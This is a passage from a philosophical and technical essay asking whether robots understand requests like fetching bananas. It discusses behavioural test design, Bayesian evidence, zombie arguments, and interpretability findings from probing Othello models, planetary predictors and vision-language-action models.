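The predictions for the represented goal assume that the robot can also search, ask questions and judge weight. A robot that can't speak might represent its goal and still fail the garbled request. The plastic fruit could fool a person too from a few metres away, so the robot should lose marks only if it puts the bunch in the basket after holding it, since a real bunch might weigh 1.2 kilograms and a plastic one a tenth of that.

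The last two changes are more useful together than separately. A robot that only listens for the word "bananas" would do nothing when the request was garbled, which looks sensible, but it would go shopping when told not to. That would support Fei and colleagues' second explanation, that a machine is matching keywords.

The robot should also be tested in trials where it is supposed to bring the fruit. Otherwise a robot that never moved would do well, since in three of the five changes it should bring nothing, at least until someone clarifies the request. We could reword the request politely, play music in the shop, or say "Don't get apples, get bananas." A robot with the right goal should ignore the first two changes and respond to the third, which contains both a negation and a request, by bringing bananas and not apples.

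Daemon described a good test of the same kind from translation work. A customer's text said that "the saw blade must be touched with the fingers" while it was still rotating. A translator who understands the sentence writes to the customer to suggest that the word "not" is missing. The shopping list that asks for two hundred bananas would test the grocery robot in the same way. Silently changing the number would be as wrong as following the list exactly.

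The testers should keep the exact changes secret until the test. If the robot's makers know that the bananas will be in the third aisle, they can add a routine for the third aisle, which is like adding an entry to Block's table. It would be better to draw the changes at random from a large set after the makers have finished the robot.

### How much one success is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare an ordinary success with a success on one of these tests. Suppose we have narrowed the possibilities to two and think them equally likely: either the robot represents its goal (*G*) or it has only memorised a routine (*M*). If it succeeds, the probability that it represents its goal becomes

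P(*G* | success) = P(success | *G*) / (P(success | *G*) + P(success | *M*)).

This short form works only because we started with even odds. All the success rates below are invented.

In the usual shop, a robot of the first kind succeeds 90% of the time and one of the second kind 85% of the time. After one success, the probability of *G* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 0.51, so we learn almost nothing. In a shop where the staff have moved the bananas, the rates are 80% and 5%. One success there raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94, even though the robot with the right goal is *less* likely to succeed there than in the usual shop. One failure there lowers the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

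The altered test is informative because a robot that had only memorised a routine would probably fail it. Difficulty alone doesn't make a test informative. Lifting a 30-kilogram crate, for example, would be hard for both kinds of robot, so it wouldn't help us work out which kind we had.

Repeating the ordinary errand adds support for *G*, but slowly. Each success in the usual shop multiplies the odds in favour of *G* by 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06, while a success in the altered shop multiplies them by 16. If the trips are independent, the robot would have to succeed 49 times in a row in the usual shop to match the support from one success in the altered shop. A robot that brings bananas home every day from the same place therefore provides less evidence for *G* than its record might suggest.

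If the makers had trained the robot on shops with moved bananas, a memorised routine might succeed there 75% of the time instead of 5%. The same success would then be weak evidence, giving a probability of only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.75) ≈ 0.52 that the robot isn't using a memorised routine. To interpret a score, we therefore have to know what the robot practised, or find out how it works by examining its internal states.

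The 0.94 also holds only if there are just two possibilities. A robot that looked for anything long and yellow would find the moved bananas just as easily, so we would need to test the robot with the plastic bunch, or some plantains, to rule out that explanation.

### Two robots that behave alike

Daemon's main claim was that a robot without experience can't understand anything. Imagine two robots that would do the same thing in every possible test, although one has conscious experience and the other has none. Let *E* be the claim that the robot in front of us is the one with experience, and *D* anything we might see it do. Since the robots would behave alike, *D* has the same probability *q* whether *E* is true or false. If *q* isn't zero, then

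P(*E* | *D*) = *q* × P(*E*) / (*q* × P(*E*) + *q* × (1 − P(*E*))) = P(*E*).

If a robot that understands what it is doing and one that doesn't behave the same way in every test, the results can't show which is which. If we started with a probability of 0.5 that a given one understands, it is still 0.5, and a thousand more tests wouldn't change it. Harder tests wouldn't help, and neither would asking the robots what they feel, because both would give the same answers.

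Philosophers discuss the same situation in people. They use "zombie" to mean someone who looks and behaves exactly like a normal person but has no conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if understanding requires consciousness, we couldn't tell people who understand English from zombies who don't. It suggests that the distinction may make no difference, but this goes too far, since it would matter considerably to the person who felt something. Still, this kind of understanding would be strange, because everyone around us could lack it without our conversations going any worse.

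The encyclopedia gives another example that counts against using conscious experience to decide whether someone understands. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly say 12, but as you heard the question, you had the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. Most people would probably say that you understood the question and had an odd experience. If you had answered 24, they would say you misunderstood it. In both cases they would go by what you did. A defender of Daemon can reply that you are at least conscious in this example, and that experience might be necessary for understanding even if it doesn't have to match what you understand.

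We still have reasons to believe that Joe has experiences, because he is built like us and we have them. Someone who accepts Seth's view that only living things can be conscious will give *E* a very low probability for any ordinary robot before testing starts, and the tests won't change it. Experience can therefore be more likely in Joe than in a robot that behaves the same way, but any such difference must come from evidence other than their behaviour.

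All this assumes that experience would make no difference to what the robot does, but Daemon proposed the language tests believing that it would. Now that computers pass those tests, Daemon can still say that experience makes no difference to behaviour. On that view, a robot's success couldn't refute the claim that robots lack understanding, and Daemon couldn't use a robot's mistakes to support it.

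## What the robot's internal workings can show

Robots that behave alike can work differently inside. Daemon thought there was no need to look inside, since people had programmed the robot and so knew that it didn't understand. I like sushi, who disagreed with Daemon about the councillors, similarly argued that computers in general don't think because they are coded.

### "We programmed it"

Ada Lovelace made this argument in 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

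Turing answered Ada Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Turing also proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and said its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

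Surprise doesn't prove much, since dice surprise us too. Lovelace's objection was also about originality, and nobody has to originate anything to understand a request for bananas. But Turing's remark about the teacher fits today's robots well. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, as Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe it, has about 400 million parameters for processing images, 2.6 billion for language and 300 million for generating movements. Engineers didn't choose these 3.3 billion numbers. They wrote a training procedure, which takes a recorded movement *x*₁ and some random noise *x*₀ and mixes them:

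*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and predicts *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The formula has no term for bananas. The engineers know the procedure completely, but they have to run experiments to find out what it produced. Toyota's robot is closer to what Daemon had in mind because people wrote its state machine by hand, though its product recognition relies on trained networks.

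Even complete knowledge of the robot's mechanism wouldn't settle whether it understands what it is doing. If neuroscientists traced every signal in a person from the moment he hears a request for fruit to the moment he picks it up, we would say they had explained how he understands the request, not that he doesn't understand it.

Daemon's own example of the bacterium has the same problem. The article Daemon quoted describes how a bacterium detects whether food is getting nearer. Its receptors change chemically, but slowly enough that their state reflects how much food there was a moment ago, and the cell can compare that with how much there is now. Daemon put the word "memory" in quotation marks and said that chemistry accounts for all of this. Perhaps it does, but a chemical explanation of how the bacterium keeps a record of the recent past doesn't show that there is no record.

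The argument is much stronger if it rests on how the robot works rather than on who programmed it. Some explanations of a success show that the ability we assumed isn't there. Once Pfungst had found that Clever Hans stopped tapping when his questioner moved, nobody had any reason to credit the horse with arithmetic. Similarly, someone might discover that the robot's arm repeats a stored movement to a place where there are usually bananas, which would explain its successes without anything we would want to call understanding. But this version of the argument requires such a discovery about the particular robot, and knowing that people programmed it isn't enough.

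### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network passes on a long list of numbers, called its activations. In the kind of network behind most vision-language-action models, each layer adds its own contribution to the list it received:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ).

Researchers can record the list after any layer, at any moment of the errand. To find out whether the list contains the location of the bananas, they can train a probe, a small separate program that estimates one fact from the activations. They record *z* on many trips where they know the bananas' location, and choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *z* + *b* is as close as possible to that location. Then they test the probe on new trips. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes such probes for π0.5, for monitoring a robot while it works.

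A probe's training examples need to be chosen carefully. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a probe meant to detect politicians may learn to detect people if none of the contrasting examples mentions a person. Similarly, a probe meant to detect bananas could learn to detect fruit in general.

If a probe can read the bananas' location from the robot's activations, the location is encoded there, but the robot may not use it. Suppose a layer has two numbers, both measured in metres along the stand. The number *c* is where the camera detects the bananas, and *s* is where they lay during training. The arm always reaches to *s*. In the usual shop both numbers are 2, so a probe can read the location from either. If the staff move the bananas to the 3-metre mark, *c* becomes 3 and *s* stays at 2. A probe that reads *c* then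 gives the correct location, but the arm still reaches to 2 and misses the bananas.

Researchers can expose the difference by changing the activations directly and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If they set *c* to 5, the arm still reaches to 2, but if they set *s* to 5, it reaches to 5. The network contained the right location, but the arm's movement didn't depend on it.

A layer in a real network contains many numbers, and several descriptions of the world may be readable from them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) observes that a probe can't show which of these descriptions the network uses. Interventions can mislead too, because forcing activations to values they would never normally take may show what a network can be made to do rather than what it normally does. If altering part of the network has no effect, that part may still have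 been in use, because later layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones.

### A board that nobody programmed

The best-known use of these methods began with Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs caught between two of the player's own. A disc that was black three moves ago may be white now, so working out the position from a list of moves requires keeping track of the flips.

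In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the team had left out of the training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening. Li compared the model to a crow outside a window that hears two players calling out their moves and starts calling legal moves itself. Someone then finds seeds on the crow's perch, arranged like the discs on the board. When that person rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

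Li's team used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. Simple linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. But a complex enough probe might be computing the board position itself rather than reading it from the model. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate model, from which a program with the right knowledge could work out the jet streams even though no variable in the model represents them. Neel Nanda and colleagues then used linear probes to detect instead whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes were almost perfectly accurate.

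Both teams also altered the model's internal record of a square, and the model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is good evidence that the model had a representation of the board and used it, although nobody had programmed one. Nanda's team found that the model seemed to rely on this representation less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. A shop is also much harder to represent than 64 squares with three possible states each.

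### Good predictions from bad physics

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts well must have found the laws behind what it predicts. They trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Those positions come from Newton's law of gravitation,

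*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them.

The team then trained the network further to predict the forces themselves, which it did poorly. When they searched for formulas that fit its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force varied as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

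This test looks at how a network extrapolates from a little new training, rather than reading its activations. The theory is that a network that had found the law would apply it to a closely related task. Vafa and colleagues did the same with Othello. They gave networks new tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether different games ending in the same position got the same answers. A network already trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one with no such training scored 0.71. Networks they trained to reconstruct the board often produced boards with some wrong squares but the same legal moves as the real board.

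A network may represent only as much of the board as it needs for the next move. This is consistent with Li's experiments, since they tested the model on the task it had learned. A grocery robot might likewise represent only as much about bananas as it needs for its usual grasp.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with the planets on the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues report that a network with continuous coordinates and some noise in its training data fits ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. They also found that if such a network is given only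 the most recent positions, it comes to represent Newton's forces.

That is a good reason not to treat the original result as a limit on networks in general. But Liu and colleagues chose the last restriction because they knew Newton's laws depend only on the immediate past, so they gave the network a substantial hint. Their results also confirm that one can't tell from good predictions which kind of physics produced them.

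### Inside vision-language-action models

In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the activity of individual units and found that this altered a robot arm's speed and how high it lifted things. There was still little work of this kind on robots when they published the paper.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models in more than 420,000 trials, nearly all simulated. They found a case where a probe can read information that barely affects what the robot does. A probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt each model had received with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. The probe result suggests that the instruction did reach the network. We would look for the same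 failure in a grocery robot by telling it "Don't get bananas".

The instruction did matter, however. When it was left blank, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% in a group of tasks where the scene left the goal open, and from 91.0% to 31.6% in a group where the scene made it fairly obvious. Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when vision is ambiguous, which seems a little too strong given the second drop. In four of the five models, they could make up for a missing instruction by editing the activations where it would have been. The model then selected the right goal, whereas random edits had no such effect, so something in those activations works like a goal.

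Researchers tested the role of location on a real arm controlled by the model π0.5. They recorded the model's activations while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl. Then they told it to stack blocks, but copied the recorded activations over those in the last two layers of the part of the model that generates movements. The arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. When they reversed the two tasks, it went for the blocks in all 26. Without any overwriting, it never did the wrong task in 49 trials. They also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the overwritten activations, the arm went to the old spot in all 50 trials, and either picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing.

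Grant and colleagues infer that the model's movements are tied to coordinates and not to objects, but their experiment seems to show less than that. Overwriting the last two of the model's 18 layers at every step is close to replaying recorded arm commands, which would send the arm to the old spot however the model had originally found it. Without the overwriting, the arm went to the object's new position, so information about the object's actual position must have affected the movement. The model still isn't always reliable. In simulation, the arm dropped the soup on the floor when the team moved a basket five centimetres.

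Wulff and Cangelosi looked at which words make a difference, in π0.5 and in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: they used a synonym, used a more general word, reversed a direction such as "left", named an object that wasn't there, or deleted everything. To locate the effect, they ran the model on the altered instruction, restored one layer to its activations under the original instruction, and measured the change in the prediction error *M*:

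effect of layer *ℓ* = *M*(altered, with *ℓ* restored) − *M*(altered).

Doing this for every layer takes a lot of computing, so the study mostly used a faster approximation. It agreed closely with the exact method for GR00T (correlation 0.95). For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09, and the approximation had the wrong sign for reversed directions, so the GR00T results are more reliable. In GR00T, reversing a direction had a large effect, but naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym. Similarly, a grocery robot asked for something that isn't there might reach for the bananas almost as usual.

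The scenes in LIBERO are few and familiar, so the model may not need the object's name. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the movement recorded for the original instruction. They say this shows that language influences the movement, not that the model interprets it correctly. An arm that moved at random when "left" was changed to "right" would also show a large effect.

### Three kinds of understanding

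Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings become useful once we stop asking for a single yes or no. They treat understanding as grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds of it in language models.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern affected what the model wrote.

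*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, and at its best keeps the facts up to date, as the Othello model did with its board.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a circle of 113 steps, like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 comes out as 13. At first it only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get new sums right as well. The researchers found that it had come to treat each number as an angle and to combine angles by rules such as

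cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Nobody had given it this method, and the researchers had to work backwards from its parameters to find it.

A model can have all three kinds and still answer badly, because it runs many mechanisms at once, some of them simple shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and cite models that contain a working circuit for logic but still tend to reject a valid argument when its premises sound silly. Their scheme suggests where to place grocery robots, though they don't discuss such robots themselves.

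| Kind of understanding | What it would mean for bananas | Toyota's robot | Vision-language-action models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal state for bananas, however they look and whatever the request calls them | Partly: it recognises products by sight, but its orders are codes | Partly: some internal states select a goal, but the object's name often matters little |
| State of the world | An up-to-date record of where the bananas are | Partly: it has a map and checks the shelf, but doesn't notice a dropped item | Partly: an arm followed an object that someone had moved |
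| Principled | A general grasp of what fetching is for, which also covers new cases | No: its programmers supplied the rules | Not shown |

### Three readings of one result

Suppose researchers one day get the best result they could hope for. They can read from a robot's activations the bananas' location, the goal of getting them and the expected feel of the peel. When they change any of these representations, the robot's behaviour changes to match.

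If researchers found that a successful robot represents its goal and compares predictions with results, as InPitzotl's argument assumed, he could fairly say that they had found the mechanism of understanding. But it is very easy to show only that a readable state guides a robot's behaviour. Anyone can open the database of Toyota's robot, read the entry for bananas, change it and watch the robot drive to the wrong aisle. If that were enough for understanding, a satellite navigation system would understand where its driver lives. InPitzotl therefore needs the whole collection of states and the connections between them, which Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise.

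Searle would say that the network's internal states are only more syntax. The man in his room could do all of the network's arithmetic on paper, and the researchers could probe his notes and find numbers that change with the position of the fruit. He still wouldn't know that there was any fruit, and the label "location of the bananas" would come from the researchers. An intervention makes it harder to maintain that the meaning is only in the label, because the arm goes to a different place when the number changes, whatever anyone calls it. Searle can answer that the number causes the movement without meaning anything. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, however, meaning consists of causal relations and history. Researchers can investigate both by using probes to see what information a state carries and studying whether training preserved the state because it carried that information.

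Daemon could accept every measurement and reply that none of them is about experience. Beckmann and Queloz have no answer to this, since consciousness plays no part in their three kinds of understanding. But the reply also removes Daemon's reason for saying that we *know* the robot doesn't understand because we know how it works. A description of the mechanism can count against experience only if we have a theory of which mechanisms produce it. Seth offers one, but applying it would mean asking whether the robot has anything like a body to keep alive, which researchers can't learn from a probe for bananas.
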